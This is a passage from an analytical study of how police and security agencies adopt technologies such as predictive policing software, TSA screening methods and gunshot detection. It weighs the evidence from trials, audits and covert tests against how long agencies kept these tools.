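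Surveys of departments' plans had been a good guide to the spread of CompStat and body cameras. The chiefs in those surveys knew what they were planning to adopt, but in 2011 a chief could promise more predictive policing without having a particular product in mind.

### Success stories, grants and secrecy

The early publicity relied heavily on Richmond, Virginia. On New Year's Eve 2003, its police used past data to predict where people would fire guns into the air, and placed officers there. The National Institute of Justice, the federal research agency, reported that random gunfire fell by 47 per cent, officers seized 246 per cent more weapons, and the department saved $15,000 in staff costs. IBM's *Fighting Crime with Predictive Analytics* (2011), a sales presentation, also featured Richmond, under the heading "Effective force deployment lowers cost and crime". The results came from one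 night in one city, with no comparison area. Officers standing where people fire guns will also seize more weapons, whatever method the department used to choose the locations.

PredPol had somewhat better evidence from Atlanta, where police tried the software in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in those zones and rose in the others. The department then expanded the software to the whole city. A comparison with other zones is much better than none, but two zones are too few to rule out chance or some other local change.

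Some testimonials are hard to reconcile with the department's own account. A sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, said on the company's website that a robbery took place ten feet from a prediction and that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a Plainfield captain who did not recognise the incident and doubted that the department had used the software "that often, if at all". Plainfield's contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. A department could pay that without a federal grant, and probably without much scrutiny from its council.

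Federal money mattered more at the start. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop predictive models, and in 2011 it supported projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana. Digital Trends puts Chicago's grant at $2 million. Unlike the British government in its camera competitions, the institute arranged an outside evaluation by the RAND Corporation from the beginning, which is why a controlled result arrived so early.

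Secrecy made later checks much harder. PredPol's founders had published their mathematics, but outsiders also needed to know where officers went, because when no crime follows a patrol's visit to a box, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. The Markup asked all 38 jurisdictions for patrol records, and only Plainfield supplied enough to analyse. In Los Angeles, basic facts about the city's programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. Chicago would not disclose the variables behind its scores. Posadas (2017) wrote in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* that secrecy and speculation had surrounded the list for most of its four years.

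### The Shreveport experiment

Police in Shreveport built their own model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each block over the next month. Their maps showed blocks with a 40 to 60 per cent chance in orange and those with a higher chance in red. For the experiment, evaluators matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the maps.

Both groups had overtime money for extra operations between June and December 2012. The three districts with forecast maps sent officers to the coloured squares, while the other three sent theirs to clusters of recent crime. The experiment therefore tested whether forecasts were better than ordinary crime maps, which a department needs to know before paying for forecasts. RAND published the results in 2014 and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

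This was weak evidence of failure, because a trial with six districts could detect only a large effect. The police also ran the programme unevenly. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial. In two districts under one command, property crime fell by 35 per cent relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. The improvement did not last, and nobody can tell whether it came from the maps, the tactics or the extra effort. Still, the report gave a chief in 2014 no good reason to replace the department's existing crime map.

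### The Los Angeles trial

The most favourable result came a year later, in a paper with seven authors. Two had co-founded PredPol and three served on its board of advisers, as they disclosed in the acknowledgements. The other two worked for the police in Los Angeles and Kent, where the data came from.

Each day the software and a crime analyst separately marked boxes of the same size on a map. To compare their accuracy fairly, the team counted crimes in boxes that officers had not been sent to patrol. The last column shows how many crimes would have fallen inside randomly placed boxes.

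| Police area | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The software's boxes contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts' boxes, which is good evidence that it was better at this task. It also saved work, since the Kent analyst needed three to four hours a day to place 80 boxes. But more than 90 per cent of crimes still fell outside the software's boxes, because the boxes covered so little ground.

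To test whether patrols in the boxes reduced crime, the team randomly chose each day whether officers in three Los Angeles divisions would receive the software's map or the analyst's, over 510 days between 2011 and 2013. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols with the software's map reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, and that patrols with the analyst's map had no significant effect.

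The 7.4 per cent is an estimate of how much more crime there would have been if nobody had patrolled the boxes. It does not measure the software's advantage over the analyst. The researchers compared the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and found about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes. But they did not assign those minutes at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they probably had more spare time on days with little crime. Some of the relationship could therefore appear even if the patrols deterred nobody.

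A direct comparison of the randomly assigned days is less impressive. In the Foothill division, 346 crimes took place on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had about 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. (The published counts for the third division leave out some of the analyst's shifts.) The estimated effect per minute of patrol was about twice as large for the software, but given the reported margins of error, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

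CEBCP, a research centre at George Mason University, nevertheless rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective" in *Micro Places*, its catalogue of policing studies. It rates the Shreveport experiment "Rigorous", with no evidence of an effect. A chief who compared only the ratings would reasonably have favoured PredPol. The Los Angeles study supports the software's accuracy much better than its effect on crime, but the ratings do not reflect this difference.

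### Philadelphia's patrol cars

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways for police to respond to a crime forecast. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, supervisors told officers at the start of each shift which map squares the HunchLab software had flagged for crime. In another they also sent a marked car to patrol the squares, and in a third an unmarked car. The fourth group carried on as usual without the software. One three-month phase in 2015 covered property crime, and a later one covered violence.

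Where police used marked cars, property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31 per cent lower than in the districts without the software. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate's range of uncertainty ran from a 73 per cent fall to a 78 per cent rise. The five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in these areas during the three-month phase, so a 31 per cent fall would mean about four fewer crimes per district. Unmarked cars brought no reduction, and neither did telling officers about the squares, which is the cheapest way to use such software and probably a common one. None of the tactics clearly reduced violence.

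The marked car did best of the three tactics, but its result does not show that forecasting helped, because the comparison districts had no car dedicated to high-crime blocks. A car sent to blocks an analyst had chosen might have done just as well. The researchers also limited the software by making it choose three squares in every district and vary them slightly, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

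### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 Chicago's police compiled a list of 426 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for some kind of preventive action. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. City-wide homicide trends showed no benefit either.

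Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list as a source of suspects for unsolved shootings. Alternatively, the people on the list may have committed more shootings than the comparison group, since matching can only balance what researchers have measured. In either case, the programme was meant to prevent shootings but had not protected the people on its list.

By 2016 the list had grown to more than 280,000 people with scores high enough to attract the department's attention. Chicago had learned little about how to help 426 people at high risk, and 280,000 was far too many for any personal intervention.

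### Checking the predictions in Plainfield

In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, made between February and December 2018, with the crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 per cent.

That figure makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in those months. Even if the software had caught every one of them once, its success rate would have been

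336 ÷ 23,631 = 1.4 per cent.

A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The more useful lesson for a buyer is that a small city does not have enough crime to fill 80 boxes a day. When officers complained in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice the size of Plainfield, the company acknowledged that the software might not be very effective where there was little crime.

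Plainfield's police barely used the predictions. Officers visited 129 of the boxes, which the department said was a coincidence. Plainfield would still have counted as a user in surveys of adoption.

### Buying after a null result

Plainfield had its contract four years after RAND published the Shreveport findings. The 38 jurisdictions in The Markup's data received predictions at various times between about 2018 and early 2021, so all of them were using or paying for PredPol's software well after the null result. Some may have bought it before 2014 and kept it. A buyer could also have argued that Shreveport had tested a home-made model, or pointed to the later Los Angeles trial. But few buyers seem to have checked whether the forecasts were better than the crime maps they already had.

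The evidence lag is hard to estimate because no reliable yearly count of buyers exists. Under PERF's broad definition, the lag is at least three years, because most of the agencies that replied were already using predictive policing in early 2011. For software that ranks map squares, the lag is probably close to zero or negative, because PredPol's field trial began only in November 2011. As with licence plate readers, early evidence did not stop agencies from buying.

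### Why departments stopped

The Los Angeles Police Department helped to create PredPol and hosted its most favourable trial, but the department's inspector general later concluded that there was not enough data to show that PredPol reduced crime. The department closed LASER, a separate programme that targeted people, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. *Police Tech*, a report by ITIF, a think tank that favours wider police use of technology, attributes such withdrawals to concerns about effectiveness, public opinion and budgets. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began as a company, banned predictive policing in 2020.

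Chicago ended its list in 2019. Its inspector general criticised the unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on access to the data. The programme had also attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. Robert McDaniel, who had only a minor record, had become a public example after police visited to warn him about his score.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further than Chicago. From 2011 it used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders, including children, and sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night. Former deputies said they were ordered to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office paid $105,000 to four residents, admitted violating their constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

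Smaller departments often stopped using the software because it added little. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that it gave them almost no new information. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. These departments' experience roughly matched what the Shreveport experiment had suggested years before.

### What became of the vendor and its methods

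PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and began selling a broader system for managing patrols. When it pitched to San Ramon, California, in 2022, it offered three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic predictions. San Ramon bought the cheapest. Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of 2023, though it did not announce this on its website.

SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. It said that it had not bought the code for predicting crime. It had less need for that code because it had bought HunchLab, another crime-forecasting product, in 2018. Geolitica's customers ended up with a larger supplier that sold forecasting alongside gunshot detection and other tools. R Street Institute finds the same pattern across the market. Companies now describe their products as "data fusion"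 or "real-time intelligence", and place-based and person-based predictions have become features of larger systems. These features are harder to evaluate or cancel than a separate product.

New York's police have used their own forecasting software since 2013. They also have a tool called Patternizr, which helps with investigations by looking for links between reported burglaries, robberies and thefts. It does not score anyone's future behaviour.

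Risk terrain modelling has also survived, with better results than the commercial products. R Street Institute cites evaluations in several cities, including Newark and Kansas City, in which crime fell after agencies acted on the places the model identified. In Newark, the model linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing group used the results to decide where to build, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. The benefit may come more from these changes than from the forecast, but the model does identify conditions a city can fix, whereas PredPol gave officers a location without a reason for the risk.

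Person-based targeting continues in focused deterrence, in which police identify the people most involved in violence, warn them directly and offer them social services. A review of about two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes reduced violence. Pasco County also identified people at high risk, but it pressured them instead of offering help. The European Union has since banned some systems that predict crime by profiling individuals.

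Britain's central government has returned to place-based prediction. In August 2025 it announced £4 million to begin work on an interactive map forecasting where crime is likely across England and Wales. It aims to have the map fully working by 2030. The Kent results give some reason to expect software to locate crime better than an analyst. But officers in Kent never patrolled the boxes during that test, so it provides no evidence that a national map would reduce crime.

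## Rare threats and secrecy in security agencies

A police department that buys forecasting software can at least count burglaries before and after, but an airport security agency has almost no attacks to count. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001, screens passengers at about 440 American airports, and years can pass without anyone trying to carry a bomb through a checkpoint. Border agencies get more practice, because smuggling and forged documents are common, but an inspector who is good at finding drugs may still miss a terrorist.

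Secrecy makes it harder to learn what works, because agencies classify most test results. A published failure rate would help attackers choose a weapon. Officials also have strong reasons to buy a technology before they know whether it works. After an attack, an official who turned down a new detector may lose their job, while one who bought a useless detector can say the agency did everything it could.

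### Why almost every alarm is false

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at 176 airports in two years. That is 650 million a year. Suppose that ten of them each year are attackers, which is probably far too many, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of attackers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 9.9 attackers on average and stop 6.5 million innocent people. The share of alarms that are real is

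9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 6,500,000) = about 1 in 657,000.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one innocent passenger in 66 million. No screening method is nearly that accurate, so agencies combine several. The table shows what happens if everyone who sets off one test takes a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

| Tests in a row | Attackers caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
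|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 6,500,000 | 1 in 657,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 65,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Three | 9.7 | 650 | 1 in 68 |

Real tests are often wrong about the same people. A traveller who is afraid of flying may look nervous to two officers in a row, so a second opinion removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

A detector can be worth buying despite its false alarms. If each of the 6.5 million took 13 minutes to resolve, the work would occupy about 700 full-time staff, a number a large agency could afford to prevent the bombing of an airliner. False alarms do much more harm when they lead to an arrest or a place on a watchlist. Officers may also stop taking alarms seriously if every one they have seen was false.

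Rare attacks make it even harder to learn whether a detector works. If attackers try a checkpoint twice a decade, it would take 50 years to see ten attempts, of which a good detector might stop nine and a poor one five. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a detector that never sounded an alarm would be right about more than 99.99999 per cent of passengers.

### The explosive trace portals

The trace portal was a booth that blew puffs of air at a passenger and analysed the particles that came loose. TSA began trying them in airports in June 2004. That August, shortly after the September 11 commission had urged TSA to give priority to screening passengers for explosives, suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that the technical capabilities of such equipment were still not fully established.

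GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested earlier models were unreliable. TSA tested the portals against only some of their 157 requirements and could not say which ones. The manufacturers also supplied configurations for the field tests that differed from those tested in the laboratory. They needed more than six months to recreate the versions that had passed, and during that time TSA decided to give General Electric a contract without competition. Officials told the auditors they had deployed the portals quickly because of the threat from suicide bombers.

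TSA bought 207 portals but deployed only 101 of them, at 36 airports. The General Electric model was supposed to run for at least 1,460 hours between critical failures, but in the first five months of 2006 it averaged 559, partly because airports are dirty and humid. TSA stopped the deployment in June 2006.

TSA decided in the summer of 2008 to phase out the portals. Blogger Paul (2009), writing on TSA's website, put the total cost at $29.6 million, including $6.2 million for maintenance. He also announced a new facility where TSA would test equipment in simulated airport conditions.

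TSA gave up the portals because they broke down and cost too much, and it never established whether they found explosives better than existing procedures did. The mistake was cheap by the standards of this field, and TSA corrected it fairly quickly. Unlike a broken machine, which staff notice within hours, one that runs smoothly but misses explosives can stay in use for years.

### Behaviour detection

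The TSA's programme for spotting suspicious behaviour, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), used trained people instead of machines. Pairs of officers watched the queue and scored passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, using a list of 94 signs and related indicators. A passenger with a high enough score got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation designed to draw out more signs. If the score rose further, the officers called the police.

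TSA tried the method at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether it was practical. It began the national programme in fiscal year 2007 at 42 airports. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million.

The research gave little reason to expect success. GAO examined four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies, and found that people who try to spot a liar from behaviour are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else.

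A 2010 study of a similar programme abroad found that passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than those selected at random. When the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

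The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, commissioned its own test and published the results in April 2011. The test compared 23,265 passengers referred under SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random, and found substantially more "high-risk" passengers in the SPOT group. The design was sensible, but airport staff carried it out badly. The officers who searched and questioned passengers knew which group each one was in. Some officers excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh person in line.

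Even a well-run comparison would have measured the wrong outcome, because "high-risk" meant carrying false documents or seriously prohibited items, or being arrested. At 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and about 8,700 of those to the police. Police arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of the 61,000, for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared cash. Skift, a travel news site, reports that SPOT led to 1,083 arrests in its first four and a half years, none on terrorism charges. Terrorists are so rare among passengers that a programme that worked could also have led to no terrorism arrests, so their absence is weaker evidence against SPOT than the research on detecting lies.

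GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit spending on behaviour detection until it had valid evidence. DHS disagreed, partly because it thought GAO's statistical methods differed from those in its own study. GAO replied that it had repeated the DHS analysis with the same methods, and that the underlying data were too unreliable for either side to use. TSA later shortened its list of behavioural indicators to 36 and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support. More than three-quarters were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators.

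According to GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony, TSA abolished the specialist post in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers into the ordinary screening workforce. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that TSA began training screeners to use the 36 indicators in August 2017, so the method outlasted the programme. The auditors had found most of the indicators unsupported a month earlier. The evidence lag is at least eight years, because SPOT's annual spending had passed half of its eventual level by fiscal year 2009 and TSA still had no sound evaluation when it abolished the post.

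### Body scanners after the failed bombing

On 25 December 2009 a passenger on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. A metal detector could not have found them. TSA was already trying out body scanners, which show objects under clothing, and had leased 15 in fiscal year 2007. Two months before the attempted bombing, GAO had complained that TSA had begun using the scanners in place of existing procedures before validating them in airports.

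According to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), TSA sped up its deployment of scanners in response to the attempted underwear bombing. TSA had earlier planned for 878 scanners. Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems* reported a new plan for 1,800 by the end of 2014, including 450 by the end of 2010, some of them paid for with economic stimulus money. Scanners had performed as well as pat-downs in trials, but federal auditors told Congress in March 2010 that it was still unclear whether a scanner would have found the bomb.

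TSA then collected little information on how the scanners performed. Staff at about half of the airports with scanners reported no results from drills with mock bombs for nearly two years from March 2011, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. TSA did not track the scanners' false alarm rates either, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2014). The same article quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson's estimate that the agency had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on almost 1,000 machines.

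Undercover tests gave a much clearer picture. In June 2015, leaked results showed that investigators from the DHS inspector general's office had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96 per cent. Chance could not explain such a high failure rate, even with only 70 attempts. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the result did not surprise TSA, because its own covert tests had shown much the same. International Airport Review reports that, after another round in 2017, a source told ABC News the failure rate was around 80 per cent.

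These failures do not show that the scanners were useless, because a scanner only marks a spot on the body, and an officer then has to search the passenger and find the object. TSA also had good reason to keep the scanners, since checkpoints that relied on metal detectors would have been vulnerable to the kind of bomb used in 2009. The scanners that TSA did withdraw, in 2013, were an X-ray model whose manufacturer could not meet Congress's deadline for privacy software.

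### The fake bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed it could find explosives from a distance. It had no power source and no working parts, and McCormick had based it on a novelty golf-ball finder that cost about $20. Iraq bought several thousand from 2008, reportedly for about $85 million, and used them at police and army checkpoints. Security forces in Niger, Georgia and other countries also bought it.

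The antenna swung when the user's hand tilted slightly, as a dowsing rod does. Such a device can seem to work well at a checkpoint. Nearly every car is free of explosives, so the device is almost always right when the antenna stays still. If it points at a harmless car, the user can blame perfume or ammunition the car once carried. A bomber who gets through will set off the bomb somewhere else, and it may be impossible to trace which checkpoint the car passed through.

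A simple test with no advanced equipment would have exposed it. In 2010 Thai scientists tested a similar British product, the GT200, by hiding explosives in one of four boxes without telling the users which one. Users found the right box in 4 of 20 attempts, and guessing would have found it in about five.

American officers had warned Iraq that the ADE 651 was worthless. The Iraqi general in charge of the ministry's bomb disposal defended it, and an Iraqi court later jailed him for corruption over the contracts. In January 2010 the BBC reported that a card supposed to tune the device to explosives contained only an anti-theft tag of the kind used in shops, and Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan. A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013, and he received a ten-year sentence.

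Iraqi police nevertheless kept using the device for three more years. The prime minister ordered them to stop in July 2016, after a truck bomb in the Karrada district of Baghdad killed about 300 people. Corruption explains the purchase better than it explains the delay, since the seller was in prison by then. Withdrawing the devices would have meant admitting that the checkpoints had given little protection, and the police had no replacement ready.

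### Covert tests and who sees the results

TSA can argue that it doesn't have to wait for real attacks to learn how well its screening works, because it runs covert tests in which people posing as passengers try to take mock weapons through checkpoints or put them in checked bags. GAO's *Aviation Security* (September 2017) reports that the agency runs about 12,000 of these tests a year. If all of them were comparable, they would give TSA's detection rate to within one percentage point, which is more precise than most police departments could be in measuring the effect of a new tool. Covert testing is therefore a good answer to the problem of rare attacks, provided that the tests are realistic and someone acts on the results.

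Both conditions have caused problems. Local TSA staff used to run many of the tests at their own airports. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in fiscal year 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Staff may have recognised the local testers, or the testers may have gone easier on colleagues. TSA began sending teams from headquarters in April 2016, and they now carry out about a third of the tests. Equipment can also deteriorate after it passes its initial tests. In 2015 and 2016, DHS tested a sample of trace detectors and liquid scanners already in airports, and GAO reported that some no longer met the detection requirements.

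Secrecy can keep test results from the people who need them. In 2025 the inspector general's investigators tested checkpoints again and questioned whether the screening technology was good enough to support a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In March 2026, five months after the final report, TSA had still not formally responded. The homeland security secretary had told Congress that the agency had carried out all of the recommendations, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this.

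Secrecy had also weakened the review of SPOT. DHS asked 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to assess its 2011 study, but did not show them the list of indicators, the data or the full report. TSA justified this by saying that the reviewers' job was to judge the method, not the indicators. Several reviewers said the restrictions hampered their work. This is plausible, because the quality of the data turned out to be one of the study's main faults.

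Agencies do need to hide some details, such as which objects screeners usually miss, because a terrorist could exploit them. But an agency can show classified results to cleared outsiders, as TSA does with federal auditors, and publish a version without the sensitive parts. Some audits reach the public in part. In October 2026, the inspector general published a summary of an audit of TSA's face recognition. The audit found that TSA was not properly safeguarding passengers' data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

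### The defence that security deters attacks

Security officials often argue that their main achievement is deterring attacks. Covert tests cannot measure deterrence, because the testers are under orders to attempt a breach. The argument is plausible, and there is good evidence for it in at least one case. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors. But other kinds of attack, such as assassinations, increased, so some terrorists had probably changed their methods.

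A checkpoint can deter attackers even if some parts of it add little. Attackers who would avoid an airport with metal detectors and bag searches may not care whether an officer is also watching their faces. To justify each part, an agency needs to know how much it adds to deterrence. In 2017 TSA had no such information for any of its measures, including the armed air marshals on some flights, who cost about $800 million a year. Officials told GAO that deterrence was difficult to model and measure.

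An agency can learn something about whether its defences deter attackers, though this is difficult. Researchers at a DHS-funded centre suggested letting covert testers choose how to attack and recording which defences they avoided. Testers may not think like terrorists, so the results would be rough, but they could show that an expensive measure did not affect any tester's plans. DHS accepted a recommendation to look into such methods.

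Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a fake detector can deter them for a while. The ADE 651, a fake bomb detector, may have put off some bombers until they learned that it did nothing. An agency that defends a detector only by its deterrent effect therefore cannot tell a working detector from a fake one.

The same gap in evidence makes it hard to judge an agency's reasons for ending a programme. In June 2025 DHS closed Quiet Skies, under which air marshals shadowed passengers TSA had flagged for extra scrutiny. The homeland security secretary said the programme cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist (Washington Times, 2025). She also said the previous administration had used it for political ends. Congressman Thompson called that claim a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*,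 2025). Like SPOT's arrest record, the lack of captured terrorists proves little about whether the programme worked. The cost and the burden on innocent travellers were better reasons to ask for evidence of a benefit.

### One buyer or thousands

A central buyer with money and a recent scare can adopt technology very quickly, as the Home Office did with street cameras. TSA's SPOT programme expanded from 42 airports to 176 in about five years, and the agency planned to install 450 body scanners in a single year. American police departments decide individually, and the share using CompStat took seven years to rise from a third to 60 per cent.

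Without that pressure, central buying can be slower than local buying. TSA wants to replace its checkpoint X-ray machines with computed tomography scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of a bag. Passenger Terminal Today reported that TSA had deployed 781 of 2,263 planned systems by September 2023. A4A's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), from the trade association of the large American airlines, says that the replacement will take until fiscal year 2049 at current funding, but would be finished by 2029 with full funding. The airlines want the government to pay for faster equipment, but their explanation that funding determines the pace is consistent with what happened after 2009.

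A central agency can also test products in a way that a town police chief cannot. TSA now tests equipment before deciding on full production. GAO found that this helped TSA identify technologies that would meet its needs, although purchases slowed when products failed their tests. Some of the delay is therefore worth accepting. If TSA had tested the trace portals for longer in a humid airport, it might have bought a few instead of 207.

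A central agency can repeat a mistake across the whole country. It may also leave researchers no airports without the technology to use for comparison, whereas the slow spread of body cameras gave them many departments to study. TSA could preserve a comparison group by choosing at random which airports receive new equipment first. But a central agency can also stop a programme everywhere with one decision, as TSA did with the portals. Thousands of police departments have to make that decision separately, and many never hear why the others stopped.

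## Why agencies keep or drop a technology

Agencies' use of most police technologies hasn't dropped after disappointing results, as it would if it followed the trough in Gartner's hype cycle. Body cameras kept spreading after the Washington trial, and British councils faced no pressure to remove street cameras after the Home Office's evaluation. Predictive policing products did decline, but only years after the Shreveport experiment.

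Use can also fall without public disappointment, as it did with crime mapping in smaller agencies. The largest recent fall came in 2026, when hundreds of contracts for licence plate readers were cancelled. The cancellations were very public but had little to do with poor performance.

### What holds a product in place

Lock-in means that contracts, stored data and habits make a product harder to leave than to keep. It often starts with a long contract. In February 2026, Savannah, Georgia, considered a three-year renewal of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. In the City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026), staff justified the long term by citing the fixed price of $274,458 a year and easier budgeting.

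A long contract can also commit a city to a technology before there is evidence of how well it works. Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract in December 2020, eight months before the original term ended, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). When the office published its critical findings in August 2021, the contract already ran until 2023.

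Renewal is easier still when a city sees no alternative supplier. The City of Sacramento (2025) says it bought ShotSpotter without competitive bids because rival products either did not detect gunshots by sound or would cost too much to cover the same area. Federal grants provide $491,879 (61 per cent) of the $806,479 set aside for the contract.

Buying several products from one supplier can make it harder to drop any of them. Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and online video storage, and departments often buy them in one multi-year contract. A department that wants different cameras may then have to renegotiate the price of its Tasers, and keep or move years of video that courts still need. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, also supplies the software New York City's police use to manage investigations. In March 2025 it announced a three-year renewal for that software, worth about $43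 million (SoundThinking, 2025). That is about twice the value of the police's ShotSpotter renewal.

Licence plate readers create another kind of lock-in, because police can search records from other agencies' cameras as well as their own. Each agency that joins makes the network more useful to the rest, but it can also become less useful as agencies leave. In October 2026 the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its contract with Flock Safety, a large supplier of the readers. He called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of the cameras.

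If an official drops a tool, voters may also blame them for the next serious crime. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract expire in June 2025. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that after a citywide shooting spree the following year, Mayor Kirk Watson said the technology could have helped police find the three suspects faster.

### How officers fit new tools to old work

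A technology that an agency keeps may still change police work very little, because officers tend to use it for the job they already do. *Understanding the Limits of Technology's Impact on Police Effectiveness* (Lum, Koper and Willis, 2016) explains this with the idea of a technological frame, the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to make sense of a technology. The idea comes from the organisational researchers Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash.

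Between 2011 and 2013, researchers interviewed 241 people in two large American departments, which they called Avalon and Greenvale. They also surveyed all the officers in both, and about 40 per cent replied. Avalon had replaced its paper reports only in 2010, while Greenvale had done so in the late 1990s and its commanders relied heavily on crime analysis. The table shows the share of patrol officers who used information technology often or very often for four tasks.

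| Task | Avalon | Greenvale |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the history of a person or place before answering a call | 69% | 64% |
| Locating suspects and wanted people | 46% | 73% |
| Deciding where to patrol between calls | 15% | 50% |
| Giving residents general information | 11% | 29% |

Officers in both departments used technology mostly to react to calls and find people. Greenvale's officers reported using it much more than the other department's officers did to plan patrols, but the interviews cast doubt on how much of this was prevention. Greenvale's crime analysts said most requests they received were for information such as names, vehicles and criminal histories. Some patrol officers complained that they had to "fight dots with cops", meaning they went to mapped hot spots to question people without knowing why.

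Officers also tended to judge a tool by whether it saved them time. In Avalon, 86 per cent of patrol officers said technology created extra work. Traffic citations fell sharply when the new system arrived, partly because some officers thought citations were no longer worth the computerised paperwork.

*Realizing the Potential of Technology in Policing* (Koper, Lum and colleagues, 2015), a longer report from the same project, describes a department whose officers disliked a new records system but were enthusiastic about licence plate readers. They saw an immediate benefit each time a reader matched a stolen car, but officers cannot see from patrol whether the city's theft rate has changed. This helps explain why departments kept buying readers after trials found no reduction in car theft.

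The 2016 study covers officers' views in two departments, so it cannot show how much these habits weaken a technology's effect on crime. The habits can also change. Officers in one specialist unit in Greenvale, who had training in problem-solving, did use crime analysis for prevention.

### ShotSpotter's alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter's sensors pick up loud bangs, and software estimates where each one came from. A company employee then reviews the recording, a step designed to take less than a minute, and alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire. The police hope to reach victims and evidence sooner, especially when nobody calls 911.

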